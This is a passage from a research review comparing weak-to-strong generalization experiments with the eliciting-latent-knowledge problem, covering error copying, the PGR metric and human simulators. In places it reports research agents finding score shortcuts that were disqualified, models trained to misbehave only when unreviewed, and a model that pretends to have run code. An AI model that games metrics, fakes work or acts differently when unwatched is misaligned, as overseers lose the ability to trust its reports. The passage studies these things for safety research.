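| | Training labels are all correct | Training labels contain learnable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Must work for every plausible predictor** | Main text of the ELK report | Appendix of the ELK report on data errors |
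| **Judged by average accuracy** | Easy-to-hard experiments | Weak-to-strong experiments |

The main text of the ELK report assumes correct labels and demands a method that works for every predictor, and a weak-to-strong experiment changes both conditions. A method that always produces an honest reporter from perfect labels would solve the problem in the main text, but it might still produce an imitator, with a PGR near zero, if a tenth of the labels were predictably wrong. Since a solution to one problem needn't solve the other, "relaxation" is too strong a word. Easy-to-hard experiments are closer to a true relaxation, because they keep the correct labels and drop only the demand to cover every predictor.

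Weak-to-strong experiments also include questions that narrow ELK leaves out, such as language tasks about ethics and reward modelling of preferences. Christiano and colleagues would excuse a wrong answer if the question is borderline or the model has no latent knowledge of the right answer, but both kinds of error lower the student's PGR.

The theorems of Friedl and colleagues show how much depends on whether a method must work in every case. Their result that learnable mistakes lead to imitation applies only to models that are optimal under all conditions. Ordinary training falls well short of that, so the result is consistent with students outperforming their supervisors. With perfect training labels, they proved only that there is a risk of imitation. That risk is enough to reject a method under the worst-case standard, but the method could still do very well on average, depending on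 how often the tests include situations that would fool the evaluator and which solution training finds.

### The case for experiments

Like ARC, Burns and colleagues thought that a single failure with a superintelligent system could be catastrophic, and that benchmark scores alone would never justify enough trust. They differed from ARC in how they proposed to study a problem that did not yet exist.

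Their setup gives quick feedback, because it doesn't need human labellers and works with any pair of weaker and stronger models on almost any task. The obvious danger is that researchers might make progress on a problem that turns out to be unlike the real one. Burns and colleagues suggested several precautions:

- Researchers should make experiments as similar to the future problem as they can, and list the differences that remain.
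- They should state the assumptions behind their results, so that others can tell when the results might stop holding.
- They should vary those assumptions to see whether the results change. In one such test, the team kept the supervisor's error rate fixed and changed which labels were wrong, and found that the student's performance varied widely.
- They should avoid techniques that are likely to stop working on superhuman models, and revise the experiments as they learn more about what those models will be like.

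They also wanted methods to be useful now, as a check that the progress was real. One milestone they proposed was to train GPT-4 to follow instructions using only GPT-3-level supervision. If nothing they found ever helped with existing models, they would take that as a sign they were on the wrong track. But they warned that empirical alignment research often prioritizes usefulness today over similarity to the future problem.

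Burns and colleagues listed among their assumptions that the concepts people care about, such as honesty, would be natural enough to a future model for training to elicit them. This was one of the main things ARC was unsure about, because a predictor might think in concepts very different from ours. Burns and colleagues also assumed that somewhat superhuman models would exist for long enough to help solve the rest of the problem, while ARC worried that they would not. Burns and colleagues did not claim that these assumptions were true by default, and wanted researchers to test them or help make them true. If both hold, a method with a good average on moderately superhuman models could be enough to get started, but if either fails, the predictors left out of the average could be the ones that matter.

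Christiano and colleagues had heard from many machine learning researchers that theoretical work on alignment lacked good feedback and had little connection to real risks. They shared many of these concerns, and agreed that it is very hard to make progress without something like experiments or proofs. They thought the builder-breaker game could play that role. Each method and counterexample has to be something they believe they could make precise, and if they try and can't, they treat it as a failure to learn from. As a result, they seldom argue about whether a method "really" solves the problem. But people still have to judge whether a counterexample is plausible and whether the model really knew better, which an experimenter with correct labels doesn't have to do.

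They also argued that theory let them test many methods on paper in the time it would take to implement one, and study problems that were hard to test in experiments because existing models were too weak. Both arguments date from 2021 and are probably less persuasive now. Models are far more capable, and AI agents can run experiments much faster than people could then, as the five-day search by Wen and colleagues' agents showed. Agents may also be able to speed up the search for counterexamples, so it isn't clear which approach gains more.

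In *My research methodology*, Christiano wanted theory to proceed in parallel with experiments, not replace them, and expected applied work to take orders of magnitude more effort even if someone found a very good method on paper. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, in which case only empirical work would matter.

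## Do strong students copy their supervisor's errors, and does the choice of supervisor decide it?

Strong students copy some of their supervisors' errors. The number depends heavily on the supervisor, especially on whether the student can predict when the supervisor will be wrong. Most of the evidence comes from the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues, who measured each student's true accuracy during training and how often its answers matched its supervisor's.

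### Signs of copying

Students much larger than their supervisors often became more accurate and then less accurate within the first pass through the data, while students only a little larger usually kept improving. A student sees each example only once in that pass, so memorizing individual labels can't explain the decline. The larger students had learned patterns in their supervisors' mistakes that carried over to new questions.

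Burns and colleagues estimated the loss from training to the end by looking at each student at its most accurate point. Stopping there would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks. Developers couldn't do this in practice, because finding that point requires correct labels. Stopping when the student best fitted held-out weak labels still left PGR on the language tasks about 10 points lower than stopping at the most accurate point. These figures may be slightly too high, since the best of many noisy measurements is often a lucky one.

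A similar rise and fall occurs in a much smaller system. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a network with 50 filters learned from a weak model's labels. With 75 labels, it fitted all of them and ended up about as accurate as the weak model. With 2,000, it became more accurate than the weak model. With 20,000, it improved at first, then got worse as training continued.

Student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer, is another sign of copying. Suppose a supervisor gets 70 out of 100 questions right. A student could match all 70 of those answers without repeating any mistakes, but if the two agree on 80 questions, at least 10 of the shared answers must be wrong. With plain finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy in language tasks, chess and reward modelling.

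The confidence loss, which encourages a student to be confident in its own answers, reduced the student's agreement with its supervisor on the language tasks, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, the student gave the correct answer more often than it gave its supervisor's answer.

Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues found this surprising because every student was trained to match its supervisor, and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. They suggested that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

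A simpler possible explanation is that larger models get fewer questions wrong, and on a yes-or-no question, repeating the supervisor's mistake is the same as getting the question wrong. The trend could therefore appear even if large and small students were equally prone to copying.

To tell copying from ignorance, we need to look at questions the student could have answered correctly. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks using the confidence loss. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but the ceiling model got right, the weakly supervised students answered 71.9% correctly, so they gave the supervisor's wrong answer to the other 28.1%. The true rate of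 copying is probably lower, because the students would have missed some of these questions anyway.

Goel and colleagues also found signs that the supervisors had taught their students something new. The students averaged 75.1% before training, about four points below their supervisors, and 82.5% afterwards. On questions the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attributed this to knowledge the students gained from the supervisor, though some of these correct answers may be luck, since two training runs of the same model can disagree on hard questions. Any improvement from teaching is not evidence that weak labels can elicit latent knowledge.

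### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Real supervisors differ in how many mistakes they make and in what kind. Burns and colleagues built artificial supervisors so they could vary only the kind of mistake.

In one set of experiments, the student was a linear probe on a GPT-4-family model's activations for questions from SciQ, a science dataset. The supervisor was another probe that used only some of the same activations, so the student could reproduce it exactly by ignoring the rest. After training on 13,000 of the supervisor's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. The student also agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.

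The team then took correct labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match the earlier labels' accuracy. This time the errors had no pattern to imitate, and the student became far more accurate than its labels.

They also combined the two kinds of mistake by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student learned to ignore the random flips but kept the supervisor's own mistakes, and was about as accurate as the original supervisor.

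For example, suppose the supervisor is right 80% of the time, and we flip 10% of its labels at random. The labels are now right 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A student that perfectly recovers the original supervisor is right 80% of the time, six points more than its labels. If the ceiling is 90%, the student's PGR is 6/16, or about 0.38, even though it has only learned to predict its supervisor.

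Human labels also mix shared beliefs with careless slips. A student could filter out the slips, become more accurate than its labellers, and still repeat every mistake they share.

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues started with correct labels and flipped as many as the real weak supervisor had got wrong. They tried flipping the labels of:

- random questions
- the questions with the longest prompts
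- the questions with the shortest prompts
- the questions the ceiling model was least confident about
- the questions the ceiling model was most confidently right about

The students' final results and their progress during training varied widely. With a real supervisor, students often improved at first and then began to fit its mistakes. When the mistakes fell on the longest prompts, students fit them much faster, because prompt length is an easy pattern to learn. With random mistakes, students often kept improving throughout training.

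In the most extreme test, the student could read the supervisor's answer in the prompt. The team added "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to every prompt, or the same text with "incorrect", depending on the weak label. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The 0.046 figure has a margin of ±0.108, so the average gain may have been zero, although several tasks showed an improvement.

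These students started with the same knowledge as those in the main experiments, but copying had become so easy that training no longer drew out much of that knowledge. The earlier gains therefore depended on copying being difficult. Reading an answer in the prompt is much easier than working out what a person would say, so the test doesn't show how a student would respond to human supervision.

### What accuracy leaves out when choosing a supervisor

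Li and Cai derived an exact formula for how much a student gains, in a simple case where the student is a linear model and we measure its average squared error. With a single supervisor, the reduction in error is:

gain = (the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent) − (the part of the truth that the student can't represent).

In their example, the supervisor's error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The formula gives these figures if the supervisor's error has parts of size 4 and 1, and the student misses 2 units of the truth. If the student can't represent the larger part, the gain is 4 − 2 = 2, so its error is 3. If it can't represent the smaller part, the gain is 1 − 2 = −1, so its error is 6, which is worse than the supervisor's.

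Li and Cai also proved that we can't always tell from unlabelled data which situation we are in. In another of their examples, two situations look identical however much unlabelled data we collect, but training on the same supervisor's labels reduces the error by 3 in one and increases it by 1 in the other. We can tell them apart with a limited number of correct labels, but ELK is about cases where nobody can supply correct labels. Li and Cai tested their results only on synthetic data, and left open how often accuracy is a misleading guide to real supervisors.

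In EleutherAI's experiments with real models, the students outperformed their supervisors on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement. But the team similarly warned that confirming such a result takes a more reliable signal than ordinary human supervision.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied a common kind of predictable mistake. Photographs of cows often show pastures and photographs of camels often show deserts, so a weak model may judge the animal partly by its background. The outcome depended on how common exceptions, such as cows in deserts, were in the examples the supervisor had learned from and in the ones it labelled for the student.

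The theory predicted that, given enough weak labels, the student would always beat its supervisor if exceptions were equally common in the supervisor's training data and the data it labeled. If they were not, the student could fail to beat its supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its gain tended to shrink as the difference grew. Experiments on image classification supported this. People supervising a superhuman model would probably face such a difference, because they would have formed their rules of thumb in situations unlike the ones they had to judge.

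Goel and colleagues asked whether a student gains more from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own. Two accurate models will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the team adjusted for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

For instance, suppose two models each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would give the same answer 82% of the time. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is.

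Students gained less from supervisors that resembled them before training. The correlation was *r* = −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the supervisor's advantage in accuracy, which also affects how much a student gains. Similarity therefore accounted for about 72% of the variation in gains before the adjustment, and about 12% of the remaining variation after it. Goel and colleagues noted that this doesn't establish causation. That would require a way to make a model less similar to another without damaging its abilities.

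They also compared 130 language models and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more. If this trend continues, a strong model may gain less from training on another strong model's labels.

Their measure doesn't quite capture the worry about human simulators, though. It shows whether a student, before training, makes the same mistakes as its supervisor, but a human simulator only needs to predict mistakes, including ones it wouldn't make itself. A superhuman model might share very few of our errors, and so look like an ideal student, but still be excellent at predicting them.

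### Why small models may be poor stand-ins for people

Burns and colleagues used the term imitation saliency for how readily a student can represent and copy its supervisor's judgements and errors. They thought it was probably lower in their experiments than it would be when people supervise superhuman models. Their students had learned in pretraining to predict text written largely by people, including human mistakes, but had not been explicitly trained to predict a small model's errors. The team therefore warned that their results might be too optimistic.

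Some evidence suggests that pretraining determines what weak labels can elicit. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during pretraining) from the open Pythia and OLMo families. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors, and gains appeared fairly abruptly, only after enough pretraining. Students also did better when their activations represented concepts linearly. Pretraining on human text may also make human beliefs easier to elicit.

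Something more salient than the truth can also mislead methods that don't train on mistaken labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They also wrote in the prompt that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

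The methods they tested became worse at identifying the correct solution, including a probe trained on correct labels from a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. Those labels did not depend on anyone's opinion, so training had not rewarded the probe for following one. A stated opinion is a cruder signal than a prediction of what people would think, but the experiment shows how an opinion can interfere with finding the truth.

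### How well can models predict human mistakes?

If models are poor at predicting human error, human supervisors may be no easier to copy than small models. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, and the results depend a good deal on whether researchers trained the models to predict people or only prompted them.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled about 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in behavioral experiments and measured how much probability language models assigned to each response. Newer base models generally predicted these responses better than older ones. Post-training, the further training that turns base models into assistants, nearly always made their predictions worse.

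In the Qwen family, this loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. It was largest on reasoning tasks and in experiments on language. This may be because base models pick up the biases and shortcuts in human reasoning, and training for correct answers then overwrites them.

This may not be reassuring for ELK, because a reporter would train on human answers, which is a different kind of post-training. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model further trained on human responses from earlier experiments. Centaur predicted people in new experiments better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Training on human judgements can therefore improve a model's predictions of people on tasks it hasn't trained on.

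*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) disputes how far this ability extends. When the researchers reworded a set of moral scenarios, models' answers did not consistently stay in line with people's. This included Centaur, although it and Llama 3.1 70B matched people better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini did.

Schoolwork is closer to ELK, because the questions have right answers that many students don't know. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), language models played students at different levels to estimate how hard mathematics questions were. Their estimates correlated with real difficulty at up to 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. But the simulated students' most common wrong answer often differed from that of real students. This mismatch wouldn't matter for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. A model can copy people's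 errors on those if it can predict which questions they get wrong.

Most of the models that were weaker at mathematics simulated students better than the stronger ones did. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) likewise found that larger models were not reliably better at judging what people find difficult. Their estimates were closer to one another than to human results. Prompting the models to act like weak students didn't fix this, because they often still solved questions that real students get wrong.

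*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem on memory tests. Models scored close to the maximum even when the prompt told them to act like people with limited memory. Their scores were closer to those of 50 human participants when they had to reduce the material to four short chunks and then answer using only those chunks.

These failures mostly show that models are bad at making human mistakes on request. Training seems to work better. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, trained models on synthetic examples of faulty reasoning. The models became more accurate at predicting the wrong answer a student would reach from a particular misconception, and at inferring the misconception from the wrong answer. Like the Centaur results, this suggests that models can learn to reproduce human errors if training rewards them for it, as it does when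 the labels contain those errors.

Predicting a particular person is harder. Binz and colleagues gave models details such as a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, and this made almost no difference to the models' predictions. So if a reporter trained on labels from many people, each person's quirks might act much like random label flips. The reporter could still learn the mistakes that most of them shared.

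### Supervision by real people

Burns and colleagues suggested testing their analogy directly by having third graders supervise the strongest available models and seeing whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors. Nobody appears to have published that experiment.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a much smaller test on a task that pretrained models do far better than people. Five annotators labelled 48 examples, and the researchers put these labels in a model's prompt. The model reached about 80% accuracy with correct supervision, but the human labels did not bring out its full ability.

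The model may have done badly because the labels gave it little information about the task, rather than because it imitated the annotators. Only 53.8% of the annotators' labels on the 48 examples were right, barely better than guessing.

Results from ordinary training are more suggestive. Canavan and colleagues cite research in which finetuning on mistaken human labels led models to imitate human errors and could leave them less accurate than the base model. They also cite a case where training on human feedback made a model's answers more convincing to people without making them more accurate. Both results show that models can pick up human mistakes through training. Testing whether they pick up human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes would require comparing the two kinds of label at equal accuracy.

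## What does the performance gap recovered reveal about which reporter was learned?

The performance gap recovered (PGR) shows how accurate a student became but reveals very little about which reporter it learned. Two students can have the same PGR even if one copies most of its supervisor's mistakes and the other copies few.

### Two students with the same score

Suppose a supervisor answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right, and the strong ceiling is 90%. A copying student repeats the supervisor's 70 correct answers and 20 of its 30 mistakes, and corrects the other 10. An independent student is right 80% of the time whether or not the supervisor is, so it correctly answers 56 of the 70 questions the supervisor got right and 24 of the 30 the supervisor got wrong.

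| | Copying student | Independent student |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the supervisor is right (70 questions) | 70 | 56 |
| Right answers where the supervisor is wrong (30 questions) | 10 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| PGR | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Student-supervisor agreement | 90% | 62% |
| Share of the supervisor's mistakes copied | 67% | 20% |

In the SmartVault, the supervisor's mistakes are the undetectable thefts, the cases where the owner most needs a reporter. The copying student would miss two thirds of them and the independent student a fifth. But the copying student is more reliable when it disagrees with the supervisor. It is right on all 10 questions where they disagree, while the independent student is right on only 24 of 38.

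We can separate these students by splitting their accuracy according to whether the supervisor was right. Let *s* be the supervisor's accuracy, *k* the share of its correct answers that the student keeps, and *c* the share of its mistakes that the student copies. On a yes-or-no question, a student that doesn't copy a mistake must give the right answer, so:

accuracy = *s* × *k* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*)

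agreement = *s* × *k* + (1 − *s*) × *c*

Subtracting one from the other gives the copying rate:

*c* = 1/2 + (agreement − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − *s*)).

This is 1/2 + 0.10/0.60, or about 0.67, for the copying student and 1/2 − 0.18/0.60, or 0.20, for the independent student. Both models' accuracies and their rate of agreement are therefore enough to work out how much copying took place. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also plotted agreement separately for questions the supervisor got right and questions it got wrong.

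The formulas need care outside this simple case. In chess, a student can make a different bad move from its supervisor's, so researchers have to count copied mistakes directly. A supervisor may also leave some questions unlabelled. Lang and colleagues treat a student's success on those questions as a separate effect from correcting wrong labels, and it needs its own accuracy figure.

### What a given score rules out

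We can also write PGR in terms of the answers that changed:

PGR = (mistakes fixed − correct answers spoiled) / (ceiling's correct answers − supervisor's correct answers).

The copying student corrected 10 of the weak supervisor's 30 mistakes and made no new ones. The independent student corrected 24 but made 14 new ones. Both made a net gain of 10 out of a possible 20, which is a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.5. A student with that PGR in this example could have corrected anywhere from 10 to all 30 of the supervisor's mistakes, so it could have copied anywhere from two thirds of them to none.

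The higher the student's score, the fewer of the supervisor's mistakes it can have copied, because every copied mistake is a wrong answer. But even with a PGR of 1, a student at the 90% ceiling still gets 10 questions wrong, and all 10 could be copies, a third of the supervisor's 30 mistakes. If the ceiling were 99%, the student could have copied at most one. A high PGR is therefore strong evidence against imitation only if the ceiling is close to 100%.

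A low PGR is just as ambiguous. A student that perfectly imitates its supervisor scores zero, as EleutherAI pointed out. But if the supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that is also right 70% of the time, with errors independent of the supervisor's, scores zero too, even though it repeats only 30% of the supervisor's mistakes.

The copying rate is more informative than PGR, though it doesn't show why the student gave a wrong answer. A student with 80% accuracy would repeat about a fifth of its supervisor's mistakes even if the two models' errors were unrelated. Goel and colleagues' adjustment for chance agreement corrects for this, giving a similarity of 0 for the independent student and about 0.74 for the copying student. Their other check counts only mistakes that the ceiling model avoids, which helps to exclude questions that were too hard for the student anyway.

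A more direct test would be to train the student again under a different supervisor with the same accuracy but different mistakes. If the student's wrong answers change to match the new supervisor's, it is copying. If it keeps getting the same questions wrong, it probably doesn't know the answers. But the test wouldn't detect copying when both supervisors make the same mistake, and human supervisors have many mistakes in common.

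### What the ceiling measures

PGR also depends on the strong ceiling, and finding the ceiling requires correct labels, which nobody will have for questions that only a superhuman model can answer. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this and used correct labels for scientific purposes and evaluation. Because they repeatedly checked their students against the correct answers while developing their methods, they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks from development.

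The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after finetuning on correct labels, which could be higher or lower than the share of answers it knew before. In the earlier example, the student scores 80%, the supervisor 70% and the ceiling 90%, so the published PGR is 0.5. If the strong model knew only 82% of the answers and finetuning on correct labels taught it the other 8 points, the student recovered 10 of the 12 points that could be elicited, or 0.83. If the model knew 95% and finetuning on correct labels failed to bring all of it out, the student recovered 10 of 25 points, or 0.4.

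There is evidence that ceilings can be too low. In their reward-modelling experiments, Burns and colleagues gave some models extra training on the text of the chatbot replies, without showing them which replies people preferred. This improved the weakly supervised students and raised the ceiling. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points when the team calculated it with the higher ceiling. The gain would have looked larger if they had kept the old one.

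Other ceilings are easier to exceed. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) adapts PGR to models that write out their reasoning. Its ceiling is the strong model after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers instead of giving it labels to match. A student trained on a weaker model's written reasoning can outperform that model, giving a PGR above 1. Goel and colleagues argued for a higher ceiling on the language tasks too, one that includes what the student could learn from its supervisor.

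Whether ceilings are too high depends on how much of the improvement came from teaching. *Bits That Count* proposes measuring this by how many bits of useful information a model absorbs during finetuning. Bringing out an ability the model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one, and sometimes a single example was enough. According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), each additional example should add less than the one before when training elicits an existing ability, but the amount gained per example may rise for a while when training teaches a new one.

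Results from a related method are fairly reassuring about ceilings. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained only a few randomly chosen parameters in each model. Training 10 to 100 parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full finetuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands could recover 95%. Most of the improvement on those tasks probably came from abilities the models already had, because so few parameters can't store much new knowledge.

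But full finetuning can also hide the difference between a model that already had an ability and one that didn't. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with bad habits rather than knowledge in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained some models to misbehave (for instance, by not mentioning an obvious danger) only when the prompt indicated that nobody was reviewing the answers, and trained control models to always behave well. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt did not distinguish the two groups.

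The team then finetuned both kinds of model on 450 open examples of the bad behavior, changing only 5% of the parameters. The models that already had the habit picked it up faster than the controls. If the team trained too few parameters, neither kind of model learned anything, and if they trained too many, the gap closed because the controls learned the behavior too.

Kane and colleagues found the same pattern in an ordinary open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes pretends to have run code. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% as much of this behavior as training all of them. The same limited training produced no angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs, two behaviors that an extensive search had failed to find in the model. They did not establish how often their method gives false alarms or misses a hidden habit. Still, a ceiling found by training very few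 parameters would probably be closer to a model's prior knowledge than one found by training them all.

A better ceiling would still not show which reporter was learned. These methods distinguish elicited abilities from taught ones, but the model may already be able to predict what people would say. If so, eliciting a human simulator could take just as few labels, bits or parameters as eliciting a direct translator.

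### How Wen and colleagues reached 0.97

Wen and colleagues reported the highest PGR described so far, 0.97, for their nine Claude agents. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. They chose this pair because the student was much more capable, the supervisor did better than guessing, and each finetuning run took less than two hours.

The experiments used three tasks, each with two possible answers: which of two chatbot replies is better, whether a mathematical solution is correct, and whether a piece of code is correct. They measured performance gap recovered (PGR) on examples held back from training, including some from another source or at a harder level. For example, the code problems in training were easy to medium, while the extra test problems ranged up to very hard.

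The four earlier methods that two of the researchers tuned by hand on the chat task were:

- training on all the weak labels
- training only on labels the supervisor was confident about
- label-free elicitation
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge

The best of these reached only 0.23. It is hard to say how much of the agents' advantage came from better ideas, because they shared their findings and code and worked 800 hours in total, far more than two people could work in a week. The agents did better when the researchers started them in different directions. Without that, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

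The researchers then tried the agents' two best methods on mathematics and code, allowing themselves to adjust the settings but not the methods. Anthropic reported these results:

| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second-best method | 0.75 | Made results worse |

The second-best method relied heavily on the answers the student gave before finetuning, and those answers were much weaker on code than on mathematics. Its failure on code is some evidence that its success elsewhere came from the student's existing knowledge.

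The same dependence may explain why the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 brought no clear improvement. Wen and colleagues used a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task with the small models, but on Anthropic's production data, the model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They suspected that they had elicited those preferences poorly, because they had only asked the model to choose between A and B in a single token.

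### Does 0.97 mean the knowledge was elicited?

The agents also found ways to score highly without using the supervisor's labels or the student's knowledge, and Anthropic disqualified those entries. Someone had to inspect the methods to find these shortcuts. PGR could not have exposed them, because it is calculated from three accuracies and a correct answer counts the same wherever it came from. The extra test data for mathematics and code did not expose them either, because the shortcuts worked there too.

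*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) calls the missing property protocol validity, meaning that getting the score requires the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. An audit of 2,385 records of agents working on 15 benchmarks found shortcuts that broke this requirement. In paired comparisons, the shortcuts inflated scores by 0.45 to 1.00. PGR is a valid measure of elicitation only if closing the gap requires drawing on the student's knowledge. This is a fairly safe assumption when a person finetunes a model once on weak labels, but a poor one when nine agents spend days looking for anything that raises the score.

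Selection can also raise the best score. With unlimited submissions, the agents could choose methods because they did well on the test set, so the test set was no longer an independent check. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up, acknowledged the same kind of problem, because its headline comparison used the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the best would score about 2.6 standard deviations too high. With a standard deviation of 0.03 in PGR, that would add about 0.08. Noise of that size couldn't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but the results on mathematics and code are better evidence of what the methods can do.

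Another drawback of the chat task for studying ELK is that its correct labels largely record people's preferences, so a model that perfectly predicted human judgements would do very well on it. The mathematics and code tasks are more relevant because a solution can look right to a person and still contain an error.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expected problems like these to get worse. They cited PGR as a metric that people designed and agents now optimize. At some point agents will probably design the metrics too, and any flaw in such a metric would affect all the research that optimizes for it. Because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, they also expected the remaining errors to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

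### Alternatives to PGR

Chen and colleagues did without a trained ceiling. Their agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, such as deception and flattery, and they scored each benchmark by the share of the distance to a perfect score that a method closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 90% of the distance on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average would be 0.63 but the geometric mean only 0.43. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall. The researchers also tested the results on a benchmark the agents never saw, and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Anthropic reported that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the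 distance, depending on the behavior.

This avoids the question of what finetuning taught the ceiling model, but it works best when we know that a perfect score is possible. A model can score perfectly on avoiding deception, but it can't report knowledge it doesn't have. If a model starts at 70% accuracy, knows 80% of the answers and learns to report everything it knows, it closes only a third of the gap to a perfect score, even though there is nothing left to elicit. Chen and colleagues contrasted the behaviors they studied with eliciting latent knowledge, which they described as hard to supervise.

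*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses PGR and adds the outperforming ratio, which compares weak supervision with training the strong model directly on the correct labels used to train the supervisor. The ratio is the strong model's error after direct training divided by the weakly supervised student's error. If direct training gives 15% error and the student has 20%, the ratio is 0.75. The student could still have a PGR of 0.5, even though training on the few correct labels would have produced a more accurate model. The comparison matters for ELK because people can usually label some easy cases correctly.

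Both of these measures need correct answers for the test questions. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives one that doesn't, by comparing the two models' internal representations. It correlated strongly with the student's performance in three sets of experiments, including one that finetuned all the parameters of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 28 smaller models as supervisors. It could help developers choose a supervisor when they have no correct labels. But it predicts how well a student will do, so, like accuracy, it can't distinguish between two students that do equally well in different ways.

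A similar problem arises in scalable oversight, the study of how to help people supervise models more capable than themselves. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) objects to ranking methods by how often the judge, whether human or model, reaches the right answer. Current models are already fairly truthful, so a judge who simply believed them would do very well without overseeing anything. The paper instead proposes the agent score difference, the reward a model gets for arguing for the true answer minus the reward for arguing for the false one.

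This measure comes closer to the concern in ELK because it captures what training rewards rather than how accurate the result is. But it compares truth with falsehood, and the human simulator gives true answers most of the time. Suppose a student earns one point whenever it matches the label of a supervisor who is right 70% of the time. Always telling the truth earns 0.7 on average and always giving the false answer earns 0.3, so the measure favors truth by 0.4, even though predicting the supervisor's label would earn 1.

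## How do weak-to-strong experiments differ in structure from the eliciting latent knowledge setting?

Most of the structural differences make a weak-to-strong experiment easier than ELK. The student has probably read human answers to similar questions, nobody has tampered with the evidence, and the questions use familiar concepts. The main exception is that the training labels contain many more mistakes than in the ELK setting. Researchers have built other testbeds that are closer to ELK in some of these respects, but they are usually less realistic in other ways.

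### Where the wrong labels fall

In ELK, people label only the cases they understand, and the reporter then has to answer questions about cases they don't. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor labels everything, and the training and test questions come from the same source. This is harder than ELK in one way, because the supervisor's wrong labels reward the student for imitating it, but easier in another, because the student also sees some correct labels for nearly every kind of test question.

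Those correct labels can help the student a lot. If the mistakes are unpredictable, the student can filter them out, as it did with randomly flipped labels. But if people labelled videos of undetectable thefts, none of the labels would be correct. ELK's simplest strategy leaves those videos out, which avoids the wrong labels but gives the reporter no training on such thefts.

The easy-to-hard chess experiment by Burns and colleagues tested a shift of this kind. The website Lichess rates puzzles by treating each attempt as a game between a person and the puzzle, so puzzles that strong players fail get high ratings. The team finetuned models on correct moves for easy puzzles, with a maximum rating between 800 and 1300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did not improve and sometimes got slightly worse.

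That is a bad sign for training on easy cases, but it isn't clearly a failure of elicitation, since the models may not have known the best moves. The slight declines are more worrying because they suggest that finetuning on easy puzzles stopped the models from giving some correct answers.

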